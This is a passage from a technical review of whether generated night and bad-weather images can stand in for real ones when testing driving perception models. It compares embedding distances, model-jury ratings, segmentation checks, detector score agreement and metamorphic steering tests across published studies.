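The researchers also measured how far the edited images were from real ones in embedding space, a check related to the drift measure used for finding coverage gaps. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to about 900 real night images and calculated

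distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where *x* is the embedding of an image, μ is the average embedding of the real night images and Σ describes how the values in those embeddings vary together. If an embedding had only one value, this would be the number of standard deviations from the average. They then subtracted the image's distance from the distribution of all the adverse conditions combined, so that features common to every street scene would largely cancel out. They did this for two networks, CLIP and DINOv3.

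| Source of night images | Accepted by the jury | Distance (CLIP) | Distance (DINOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real night | 100% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 135.0 | 179.8 |
| Qwen | 95.8% | 185.0 | 216.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 84.0% | 130.3 | 223.8 |
| Flux | 17.6% | 219.8 | 188.6 |
| imgaug | 15.8% | – | – |
| albumentations | 12.5% | – | – |

The two checks disagree sharply. The jury accepted the best editors' night images almost as often as real ones, yet in CLIP's embedding space the four editors' images were 65 to 110 times as far from the real night distribution as real images held out of the fit. (Ruck and colleagues don't list night distances for the two libraries.) The ratio means little, because the distance is a difference that can be zero or negative. For rain, the best editor's ratio was 45 only because the real images averaged 0.2. But the night gap is also large in absolute terms,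 at 130 versus 2. Different streets cannot explain it, since snow and fog images made from the same 40 photographs came within 15 of their real counterparts.

Ruck and colleagues blame the embeddings, which they think respond mainly to overall colour and brightness. They looked at the images on which the two checks disagreed most. All three models rejected some Flux images that were almost completely black, but the distances for these images were only 92 to 142. All three accepted images from Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and convincing lamps, which had distances of 337 to 406. These cases were chosen for being extreme, but they show that an image can measure as closer to real night simply because it is black.

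The jury may also be too lenient. The embeddings may reflect real faults, such as leftover daylight or missing noise, that the jury's models overlook. The jury's instructions required objects to remain visible, but objects are often hard to see on a real night, as the Dark Zurich annotators found. Under that rule, the jury could reject an image in which a pedestrian is correctly dark and accept one in which the pedestrian is too bright. The jury was right to reject the black Flux images, but that doesn't show that the images it accepted were dark enough. Both explanations may be partly right, and the study has no evidence to distinguish between them.

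The models did not apply the same standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two accepted 72% and 76% of the edited ones. Ruck and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With acceptance rates of 76% and 44%, Claude and Gemini would agree on about 47% of the images by chance. Their kappa was 0.37, or agreement on about two-thirds of the images. Claude and GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.69, or agreement on about 88%. Gemini may have detected faults that the others missed, or it may apply a stricter standard. The order of the four editors across all conditions was the same with Gemini alone as with the other two models, so Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank methods rather than as absolute measures of quality.

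No people judged the images. Ruck and colleagues cite a survey in which model scores for image edits correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.94, but they caution that the survey covered general edits and may not apply to driving scenes. They also didn't run a detector or any other driving system on the images, so the 95.8% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 96% of the images would give a correct test result. The sample is also small. Even if an editor had preserved every label in 40 images, it could still spoil up to 7% of scenes at the 95% confidence level.

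### Comparing the scene before and after

The jury gives one verdict on a whole image, but a tester mainly needs to know whether the labelled objects are still there. The tester can check this more directly by running a segmentation network on the original and generated images and comparing the two maps, which will differ where an object has vanished or appeared.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, developed a score of this kind called OC-TSS (one-class targeted semantic segmentation). It compares only the class that matters most to the system under test, such as vehicles for a vehicle detector or the road for a lane-keeping system. They tested it on simulator images made more realistic by pix2pix and CycleGAN, with versions of each network taken from early, middle and late in training. The driving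 software should make small errors on images that score well.

The correlation between the OC-TSS difference and the detector's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 across the six networks for vehicle detection, and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. Comparing all the relevant classes gave a lower correlation for vehicles, from −0.09 to 0.26. Structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two images are, was misleading for vehicles with pix2pix, because the more similar images had slightly larger errors. Checking one relevant class therefore works better than checking the whole image, but even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error. The images contained too few pedestrians to include in the test, and the test did not compare day images with night images.

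Baresi and colleagues used OC-TSS as a filter in their simulator study. Their version scores how closely the road's shape matches between two images, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same shape. To choose a threshold, they scored 150 simulator images of straight roads, left bends and right bends against one another. A low threshold lets through images in which the road has changed, so a system could be marked as failing even though it correctly followed the road it was shown, while a high threshold discards good images and slows generation. They considered letting through changed roads the worse error and chose 0.9.

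They then asked people whether the road had the same shape in 108 pairs of images, half of which the filter had accepted. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | Same road, according to people | Different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report the three wrongly accepted pairs as 3% of the total. But a tester uses only the accepted images, and 3 of those 51, or 6%, were wrong. The filter also discarded usable images, since people considered 16 of the 36 rejected pairs valid. The table leaves out the 21 pairs without a consensus, 18 of which the filter had rejected. Overall, the filter's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with people's answers.

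An image could pass the filter without being realistic. In another survey, people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the realism of images that had all passed. They rated images edited by written instruction lower than those in which the generator had repainted everything except the road. Realism therefore has to be checked separately from the labels.

A threshold that suits roads does not suit pedestrians, so the tester needs to compare each object separately and use a lower threshold for small ones. Suppose the check measures the overlap between the two maps, and a scene contains a nearby pedestrian of 60 × 170 pixels and a distant one of 10 × 25. If the generator erases the distant pedestrian, the overlap for the whole class is still 10,200 ÷ 10,450, or 0.98, and the image passes. If the check compares each pedestrian separately, the erased one scores 0 and the image fails. But if the distant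 pedestrian shifts sideways by one pixel, their overlap is only 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 would also reject an image whose label is still usable.

Darkness causes a more serious problem because the segmentation network may miss a pedestrian who is still there, as Ning and colleagues warn can happen in bad weather. Suppose a generator draws 100 pedestrians correctly at night, one per image, and the detector under test misses 20 of them. If the segmentation network also misses 15 of those 20 and the filter removes their images, the detector is left with 5 misses in 85 images, and its miss rate appears to be about 6% instead of 20%.

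Roads and buildings are large enough that map comparison can still catch many of the generator's changes to them at night. For pedestrians, a person has to decide whether each one is missing, correctly dark or too bright. Checking every image would take up much of the time that generation saves, so a tester might check all the detector's misses and a random sample of its detections. The misses would include any pedestrians that were impossible to detect, and the sample would give an estimate of how often the generator makes pedestrians too easy to find.

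## Whether scores on generated night images match scores on real ones

A detector may respond to details that people and checking software overlook, so a generated night image can pass every check and still give the wrong score. The most direct test is to run the same detector on generated and real night images and compare its scores. Few researchers have done this, because labelled images from real nights are scarce. Night is still a useful trial for the method because some real images exist. If the scores disagree at night, a tester has little reason to trust scores on generated images of rarer conditions with no real images to check against.

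### Four ways for scores to agree

Scores can agree in level, in ranking, by class or on individual objects, and different decisions depend on different kinds of agreement.

- **Level:** a detector gets about the same score on generated and real nights. A developer needs this to decide whether a detector is good enough for the road.
- **Ranking:** the detector that does better on generated nights also does better on real ones. This is enough for choosing between detectors.
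- **Class:** the level or ranking also matches for pedestrians, cars and motorcycles separately. A tester who cares mainly about pedestrians needs this, because an average over classes can hide a large error in one of them.
- **Object:** a detector that misses a certain pedestrian in the generated scene would also miss her in the real one. Engineers need this before they spend time fixing a particular failure.

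### A matching average with mismatched classes

The Volkswagen study by Xu and colleagues includes an early comparison. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on 3,511 real day images from California highways and tested it on two sets of 149 images. One set showed real nights, and the other consisted of day images that their CycleGAN had turned into night. They trained five copies of the detector and averaged the scores:

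| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, generated night | Score, real night | Score, generated night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 | 0.392 | +0.203 |
| Large vehicles | 227 | 180 | 0.132 | 0.051 | −0.081 |
| Motorcycles | 12 | 21 | 0.294 | 0.119 | −0.175 |
| All (mAP) | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 | 0.188 | −0.017 |

The overall scores differ by only 0.017, which is less than the standard deviation between the five copies (0.021 on real nights and 0.026 on generated ones). A tester who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the generated nights were an excellent substitute. But the mAP is the mean of the three classes, and their errors have opposite signs:

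(0.203 − 0.081 − 0.175) ÷ 3 = −0.018

The average error is 0.153 when signs are ignored, about nine times the average with signs included. The match also depends on giving each class the same weight. If each class counted in proportion to its number of objects, the overall score would be 0.18 on real night images and 0.34 on generated ones. The order of the classes is also wrong, since the detector did best on motorcycles in real night images but on cars in generated ones.

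Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the mix of objects. The generated images kept their daytime traffic, with about 7 cars per image compared with 14 in the real night images. AP doesn't depend directly on the number of cars, but a busier road has more cars that are distant or partly hidden. Object size alone can have a large effect on scores. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) sorted the people in a set of photographs into ten groups by size, and their detector had an mAP of 0.11 for the smallest group and 0.36 for the next smallest.

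Xu and colleagues' daytime scores suggest that traffic does not fully explain the difference. On real day images, a similar detector scored 0.865 for cars and 0.605 for large vehicles. It had also been trained on generated night images, but this made little difference to its overall daytime performance. Scores on real night images were 78% lower than these daytime scores for both classes. On generated night images, they were 55% lower for cars and 92% lower for large vehicles, even though the day and generated night images showed the same kind of traffic. The generator may therefore have made cars too easy to detect and large vehicles too hard.

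The motorcycle scores are unreliable because the real night images contain only 12 motorcycles. If a detector found 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 10% to 65%. The spread between the five copies doesn't include this uncertainty, since all five were tested on the same 12 motorcycles. Motorcycle AP makes up a third of the mAP, so a change of 0.1 in motorcycle AP would move the mAP by 0.033, twice the difference between real and generated night images.

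The detector made the same error in a real night image and a generated one. It drew a box around only the lower half of a truck and labelled it a car, probably because the headlights lit only that half. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that generated night images can reveal real weaknesses in a detector. But they call their results inconclusive on whether scores from generated images alone can validate one.

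### Two detectors on one dataset

In the Kitware study, Hashemi and colleagues compared two copies of the detector Faster R-CNN on images from BDD100K. One had learned from 5,000 real day images and the other from the same images plus 5,000 real night images. Neither had learned from generated images. The researchers made the night test images with CycleGAN-Turbo, a diffusion model trained to translate there and back like a CycleGAN. They measured mAP at an overlap of 0.5:

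| Test images | Day-only detector | Day-and-night detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Generated night | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Real night | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Original set, short of night | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Original set + generated night | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| Original set + real night | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On night images alone, scores on generated and real images are close. The day-only detector scored 0.018 higher on generated images than on real ones, while the detector trained with real night images scored exactly the same on both. The benefit of training with real night images was therefore slightly smaller on generated images (0.039) than on real ones (0.057).

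The two detectors also ranked in the same order whether generated or real night images were added to the test set. On the original test set, the day-only detector scored 0.005 higher. The other detector scored 0.014 higher with generated nights added and 0.016 higher with real nights added. Hashemi and colleagues describe these last two margins as significant but report no variation between training runs. In repeated runs by Xu and colleagues, scores on night images varied by more than either margin, so both margins could easily be due to chance. With only two detectors, a random ranking would also match half the time, so the scores on night images alone are stronger evidence.

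In the table, generated nights were no harder than real ones for either detector, yet adding them to the original set gave scores about 0.025 lower than adding real nights did. The scoring software sorts the boxes from all images together by confidence, so the mAP of a combined set is not the average of its parts' mAPs. If a detector drew wrong boxes with high confidence on generated images, those boxes would lower the combined score more than the separate ones. Hashemi and colleagues don't examine this discrepancy, but they do say that detection was worse on generated images than on real ones, and they suspect that their generator's limited resolution loses fine detail.

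The result with the wrong generator is harder to explain. This generator was trained on wildlife cameras and makes street scenes look like grey infrared pictures. The two detectors scored 0.366 and 0.409 on its images, at least as close to their scores on real night images (0.354 and 0.411) as their scores with the right generator. Anything that makes objects harder to see by about the right amount might produce similar scores, so the match doesn't prove that the generated images resemble night. Blurred or noisy day images would have tested this explanation, but the study included none. The detector trained on real night images still outperformed the other on the grey images, so they may share some feature with night, such as weak colour.

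The choice of generator mattered much more for the wildlife photographs. Two classifiers, one trained on day images and the other on both day and night images, predicted whether a picture contained an animal. On real night images, the day-only classifier had an F1 score of 0.073 and the other had 0.445. On images from the generator suited to wildlife photographs, they scored 0.100 and 0.452, but on images from the one trained on street scenes, they scored 0.282 and 0.341. Even if the choice of generator makes no difference in one experiment, a tester can't assume that it won't matter in another.

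The generator that gave good agreement on the street scenes was trained on night images from the same collection as the real test images, a close match that Hashemi and colleagues consider essential for testing. The agreement therefore applies to a tester who has many night images from the right cameras and lacks only their labels. They also tried hand-written prompts with a large general-purpose model and report, without giving scores, that the images were unreliable as test data.

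### Ranking 40 models without night driving images

An older study is closer to the case where a condition has no recorded data. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, collected 40 public segmentation models, all trained only on the mostly clear daytime streets of Cityscapes. They also used Cityscapes to train a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion to turn a map of object classes into a street image, then added a condition such as "night" to the text prompt. This training included no night driving images, although Stable Diffusion had almost certainly learned from other night photographs.

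They scored each model on the generated images and on ACDC's real ones by mean overlap (mIoU), which compares predicted and labelled pixels class by class. They also generated Indian streets and compared those with a real dataset from India. To compare the two sets of scores, they calculated the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance of the real and generated scores ÷ (standard deviation of the real scores × standard deviation of the generated scores)

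A correlation of 1 means that the 40 models' scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation does not measure how close a model's score on generated images is to its score on real ones.

| Source of test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
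| GAN trained on real adverse images | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

These correlations need a baseline, because a good model tends to do well on any test. Loiseau and colleagues used each model's score on the ordinary Cityscapes validation images. For fog, those scores already had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on real fog images, so the fog images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing. For night, the correlation was more than twice as high with generated images as with Cityscapes images. Generated images were therefore most useful for night, the condition that differed most from the training data.

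A correlation can be translated into the number of wrong choices it would cause. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of pairs of models that a test puts in the wrong order is

wrong pairs = 1/2 − arcsin(r) ÷ π

At *r* = 0.85, scores on generated images would put about 18% of model pairs in the wrong order, or about 140 of the 780 possible pairs among 40 models. Cityscapes scores, whose correlation with real night scores was below 0.43, would put at least 36% in the wrong order. Most of these errors are between models with similar scores, but they still matter because a developer rarely has to choose between a very good model and a very bad one. The 40 models range from small networks for phones to large recent ones, and the correlation would probably be lower among the best five alone.

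The sample of 40 models also limits the precision of these figures. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.73 to 0.92, a range too wide to identify which of the three generators is best for night. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. For example, eight belong to the SegFormer family, and three of those are versions of the same network.

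The correlations for individual classes at night are lower. The correlation was 0.72 for people, which would put 24% of pairs in the wrong order. It was 0.71 for cars, 0.64 for bicycles, 0.39 for motorcycles and 0.32 for buses. None of the 19 classes reached the overall score's 0.85, because averaging over classes cancels some of their separate errors, as it did for cars and trucks in the Volkswagen study. Loiseau and colleagues link the low value for buses to the small number of buses in the night images. The overall correlation would mislead someone choosing a model for its performance on buses.

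The result is also limited because none of the 40 models was trained on night images, so the study ranks them by how well they perform in an unfamiliar condition. Most developers of self-driving cars train on some real night images, and their systems may differ in ways this test doesn't capture, such as how well they handle glare. The Kitware comparison includes only one detector trained on real night images.

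Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. More images from the same generator reduce random variation but not errors that the generator makes consistently.

They also measured the FID, a common measure of how far apart two sets of images are in embedding space. Compared with real night images, the GAN's night images had an FID of 254, worse than unedited day images at 237 and Stable Diffusion's night images at 180. Yet the GAN's images predicted the real results almost as well as Stable Diffusion's, with a correlation of 0.83. Like the grey street scenes from the wildlife generator, they were far from real night in embedding space but still gave useful scores.

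### What a generator adds to a simple filter

Simple image filters provide a baseline for judging a correlation of 0.85. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models on real images from ACDC and on Cityscapes images altered with 15 standard filters, including blur, noise, image compression and artificial snow. The models' average scores across all the filters had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on the real images.

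A blurred street at noon looks nothing like a street at night, so this correlation probably comes from the tendency of robust models to cope with any disturbance. Agnihotri and colleagues take it as evidence that testers don't need to go out and photograph adverse conditions. Their results for separate conditions support that much less:

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
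| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

For snow, the filter predicted real results as well as any generator that Loiseau and colleagues tried, although the two studies used different models. A tester who only wants to rank models by how well they handle snow may not need a generator. For fog, the filter that overlays frost on the image predicted real results better than the filter that imitates fog.

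At a correlation of 0.270, the brightness filter would put 41% of pairs in the wrong order at night, little better than the 50% expected by chance. This is not a fair test of simple methods, because the standard version of the filter makes images brighter. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well plain darkening would work.

The fog results also show how much these correlations depend on the models tested. Loiseau and colleagues tried a fog filter from the same collection on their 40 models and obtained a correlation of 0.70, twice the figure that Agnihotri and colleagues report. That was still below the 0.78 from unedited Cityscapes images, while fog from SDXL, the larger generator, reached 0.89.

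Pais and colleagues tested darkening properly, starting with RAW files, which store a camera's measurements before it processes them into an ordinary picture. From these they calculated how many electrons each pixel had collected, which is proportional to the light that reached it. They then reduced the light, gave the image the noise the sensor would produce at that level, and raised the gain, the electronic amplification that cameras apply in the dark.

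They matched 500 people photographed in normal light with 500 others of similar size photographed in low light. They darkened each normal photograph until the person in it was as dark as the match, ran a detector on both sets, and repeated this three times with different people:

| Images of people | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real low light | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Darkened, with correct noise and gain | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
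| Darkened, without the noise model | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Darkened, without adjusting the gain | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

The scores themselves are close for the class that matters most, and this comparison involves no generative model. Matching people by size here removed much of the uncertainty about the mix of objects that affects the Volkswagen comparison. The camera settings affected the score more than the noise did. Leaving the gain unchanged lowered the score by 0.05, while leaving out the noise model raised it by 0.02.

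The scores agreed less when a detection had to fit the label more tightly. At an overlap of 0.75, AP was 0.24 on real images and 0.29 on darkened ones. The darkened images may be too easy. Pais and colleagues raise another possibility, that annotators draw less accurate boxes in the dark, while the darkened images keep the accurate boxes from normal light. In that case, part of the disagreement comes from the labels on the real images and would remain even with a perfect generator.

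Darkening an image reduces the light everywhere by the same factor, so it can't switch on a street lamp, remove the shadow of a parked car or make headlights reach one pedestrian and not another. Those effects are the main reason to use a generator. The extra work and the risk of altered objects are justified only if scores on generated images predict scores on real night images better than scores on evenly darkened images do. Xu and colleagues, Hashemi and colleagues, and Loiseau and colleagues don't report that comparison.

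### When the ranking changes

The clearest recent example of scores failing to match comes from drone research. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user would choose the same model with generated images as with real ones. The tests didn't include night images or self-driving cars, but the models had to find debris on roads and traffic seen from above.

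The debris test went well. The researchers used an image editor to add debris to real drone photographs, then had people check every image and draw the boxes. Four models scored between 0.08 and 0.21 lower on the 200 generated images than on 76 real ones, measured by F1, but their order was the same:

| Model | F1, real | F1, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.542 | 0.443 |
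| LocateAnything | 0.518 | 0.395 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 |

Zhi and colleagues used the bootstrap to check whether chance could explain the order. They drew new test sets at random from the existing images, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. Gemini came first in all 10,000 draws on both real and generated images, but there was not enough data to determine the order of the other three.

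The models also made different mistakes on the two sets. Rex-Omni found about as much debris per generated image as per real one, but its false boxes rose from 1.9 per real image to 10.2 per generated image. A developer relying on the generated test would have worked on reducing false alarms that were much rarer in real photographs.

The traffic test used 446 images from another generator and 1,610 real ones from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. This time the order changed:

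| Detector | AP, real | AP, generated | Rank, real | Rank, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5% | 26.4% | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1% | 39.1% | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0% | 31.4% | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3% | 31.2% | 4 | 3 |

The best detector on real images came last on generated ones, and three of the six pairs of detectors switched order. The real scores span only 2.2 percentage points, and Zhi and colleagues did not run the bootstrap here, so the true order on real images is uncertain. But the gains on generated images ranged from 6 to 20 points, and a test with a 14-point difference in gains cannot be used to rank detectors that are only 2 points apart.

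The sets also showed different scenes. The generated images depicted situations such as fires, illegal fishing and street vendors, and included some traffic. Zhi and colleagues found that these images had too few small objects compared with real photographs of the same situations. A quarter of the real boxes fell below a certain size, but in three of the five situations about 1% or fewer of the generated boxes did. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove why the ranking changed. Still, a generator that leaves out small objects will favour detectors that mainly struggle with small objects. The same could happen at night if a generator leaves out distant pedestrians.

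The results for the traffic detectors differ from those for the 40 segmentation models partly because the detectors were nearly equal in quality, so errors in the test determined their order. The segmentation models that Loiseau and colleagues compared differed greatly in quality, and Gemini led the debris test by a wide margin. With differences this large, generated images ranked the models correctly in both cases.

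### Why training gains are weak evidence

Many papers on generated driving images report that training on them improves detectors. Xu and colleagues raised their detector's mAP on real nights from 0.205 to 0.445 by adding 3,511 generated night images to the same number of real day images. Generated images were nearly as useful as real ones in equal numbers. Adding 150 real night images to the day images gave an mAP of 0.379, and adding 150 generated ones gave 0.343. Usefulness in training does not establish that the generated images resemble real nights closely enough to serve as a test.

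The results by class contradict this, because the generated nights were good training data even for classes on which their test scores were wrong. They made cars look far too easy to detect and trucks far too hard, but training on them raised the score on real nights from 0.189 to 0.431 for cars and from 0.132 to 0.468 for large vehicles.

Errors in generated images matter more in testing than in training. During training, each image adjusts the detector slightly, and the errors of thousands of images can partly cancel. Even a night scene that is much too bright helps if the detector learns something useful from it, such as how a car looks when only its lamps are visible. The researchers then measure the result on real images, so a bad generated image can at worst reduce the gain. When the test itself uses generated images, scenes that are too bright make the score too high, and the researchers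 can't detect this from the test alone.

Images that improve a model's performance in a condition are not necessarily a valid test of that condition. When Shapiro and colleagues trained models on real images from one condition at a time, snow and rain images improved performance in fog more than fog images did.

Loiseau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adjusted their models' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. Adjusting the models on generated rain improved this match on real rain for all 40 of them, but so did adjusting them on a mixture of generated conditions and places that left out rain. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the generated rain was accurate.

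A separate experiment in the same study directly compared how realistic generated images need to be for training and for testing. The researchers painted objects that don't belong on a road, such as elephants and sofas, into Cityscapes images to test whether models could recognise them as unknown. From 23,040 of these images, they selected 656 that looked realistic. Test results on the selected images had a correlation of around 0.8 with results on real unknown objects, and the correlation was lower for the full set. The two sets worked equally well as training data. At a setting that finds 95% of the unknown pixels, one model's false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 8.1% after training with the selected images and to 8.2% with all of them.

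George and colleagues improved two pedestrian detectors by training them on generated night images, but they measured the improvement on one dataset and warn that it may not carry over to other cameras or places. They also argue that the suitability of such images depends on the task as well as realism. A training gain can't replace a comparison of scores on generated and real images, but it is a useful first check, because images that don't improve a detector's performance on real nights would be unlikely to test it well.

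### Comparing the same object

None of these comparisons shows whether a detector misses the same objects in generated and real images. Suppose both sets contain the same 100 pedestrians and the detector misses 20 in each. The difference between the two miss rates depends only on the pedestrians it misses in one set but not the other:

difference = (missed only in generated images − missed only in real images) ÷ all pedestrians

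If a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in real night images and 20 of the same 100 in generated ones, the failure rates are equal however many of the misses are shared. If 15 are shared, the detector misses 5 pedestrians only in the real images and 5 only in the generated ones. If 4 are shared, which is the number expected by chance, each of those counts is 16. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the second case, the generated test gives the correct failure rate but no information about which pedestrians the detector misses in real images.

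Comparing scores on real and generated night images requires pairs that show the same scene. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses such pairs, though its synthetic images are computer graphics and it does not test night scenes. It matches real drives from the KITTI dataset with copies in Virtual KITTI 2, where the camera follows the original path frame by frame. Three models with fixed settings process both versions. One predicts the steering angle, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Because the viewpoint and traffic match, any difference in a model's output comes from how the images look.

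The parked cars in DarkDriving would allow a similar comparison for night. A tester could use a generator to turn the dataset's day images into night images, run a detector on these and on the real night images of the same street, and check whether it misses the same cars in both. Because the cars are parked, each one appears in both sets at nearly the same size and position. Repeated frames of one car would count as a single example, and the result would apply only to cars. A comparison for pedestrians would need dummies that stay in place from day to night.

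## Which failures generated conditions expose, and whether recorded data would have missed them

A generated test can reveal a real fault even if its scores are inaccurate. For example, it may show that a detector misses pedestrians in front of a brightly lit shop window. Studies report thousands of failures on generated images, but it is hard to tell how many are both real and absent from existing recordings.

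### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would give recorded and generated tests the same budget, group the failures by cause, and try each generated failure again under the real condition. An invented example shows how much these steps can change the result:

| | Recorded tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 40 | 200 |
| Separate causes | 8 | 12 |
| Causes the other method missed | 3 | 7 |
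| Of these, causes that are real | 3 | 3 |

Generated tests and recorded data each exposed three real causes of failure that the other missed, so the developer would want both. The generated tests produced five times as many failures, but many of the 200 failures share a cause, and four of the seven causes that only the generated tests found are faults of the generator.

Generated and recorded scenes can be compared using equal numbers of tests, to find out whether a generated scene reveals as much as a recorded one, or equal spending, to find out which kind the developer should buy more of. Equal spending favours generation because each extra generated scene costs so little. Either way, the recorded scenes have to show the same condition as the generated ones. A thousand generated night scenes, for example, should be compared with a thousand recorded at night. They will probably reveal more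 failures than a thousand recorded mostly by day, but that only shows that night driving is difficult. The tester should also count scenes instead of frames, since 200 frames of one encounter amount to little more than a single test.

To group failures by cause, the tester can change one detail at a time. If a lighter coat makes 150 of the 200 failures disappear, dark coats probably explain them. Rebuilding a scene on a test track costs far more than generating it, so the tester would rebuild only a few from each group. A random choice is best, because failures in the most convincing images are the most likely to be confirmed, and testing only those would overstate how many are real.

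### The steering-angle rule

Counting failures normally requires knowing the right answer for each image. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether the answers for related inputs are consistent with each other. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still test a calculator by checking that the sine of −37 degrees is the same number with the opposite sign. In driving, the usual rule is that a network that steers from camera images should choose about the same angle for a scene in fog as in sunshine, because the road bends the same way in both.

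Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this rule to Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering networks that had done well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They added fog and rain with Photoshop filters and also tried simpler changes, such as blur, rotation and extra brightness. Demanding identical angles would be too strict, because a car can follow a road safely at slightly different ones. They therefore tolerated errors up to a multiple, λ, of the network's usual error:

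(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × average squared error on the original images

Chauffeur's average squared error was 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. At λ = 5, its angle can be off by √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or almost 14 degrees, before the test counts a failure. This version of the rule also uses the human driver's angle, so it isn't strictly free of labels.

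The number of failures depends heavily on the tolerance:

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Failures in fog | Failures in rain | Failures after simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 14° | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 19° | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

The last column includes only changes that left a network's average error close to its original value. Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5 and reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from a search that combined several changes. They then checked the images by hand and judged the steering safe in 130 cases, or 2%. They call this review subjective, and it did not cover whether the fog looked real.

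About 65% of the failures (4,112) came from one network in one condition, Rambo in fog, and could have a single cause. DeepTest also had no equivalent of night, because its brightness setting only made images brighter.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that such filters look unrealistic, with fog that resembles smoke over a dimmed photograph and rain drawn as lines. They used a GAN called UNIT to turn sunny highway recordings into snow and rain. UNIT learned each condition from 1,000 frames of a single YouTube video. The one for rain was called "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". Their rule compares the network's two angles directly, without the human's, and counts a failure when they differ by more than a fixed tolerance:

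| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn had the same number of failures in rain at both tolerances, 5,279, so every one was an error of more than 40 degrees. That looks like one general breakdown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames.

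Another possible explanation is that Autumn steers from the apparent motion between frames rather than from the picture itself. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the texture of the snow or rain can change from one frame to the next, which would look like motion. Rambo, the network with the most failures in DeepTest, also works from differences between successive frames. This can't be the whole explanation, since Rambo failed only 27 times in DeepTest's rain, but a fault in the generated video could produce thousands of apparent driving failures in this way.

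The steering rule can also miss failures. A network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would give the same angle in every condition and pass DeepRoad's test. A network that makes the same mistake by day and at night would pass too.

This rule works well for steering at night, because darkness does not move the road. It works less well for speed, because a careful driver slows down when the headlights reach only a short distance. For pedestrian detection, a rule that the detector must find the same people by day and at night would count a failure whenever the generated night image realistically hid someone in the dark.

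### Predicting crashes with a diffusion model

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion XL. They used drives from Udacity's simulator, recorded in several kinds of light and weather, during which the steering network DAVE-2 crashed 196 times. The diffusion model altered the camera images by either changing the background slightly, adding snow or narrowing the lane. If the steering angle, smoothed over time, changed by more than a set tolerance, the software predicted a crash.

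Adding snow worked best and predicted 141 of the 196 crashes. DeepRoad's method predicted 44, and the best of several monitors that flag unfamiliar images predicted 108. Adding snow also gave the highest precision. A crash followed 66% of its warnings, compared with 37% for the best monitor.

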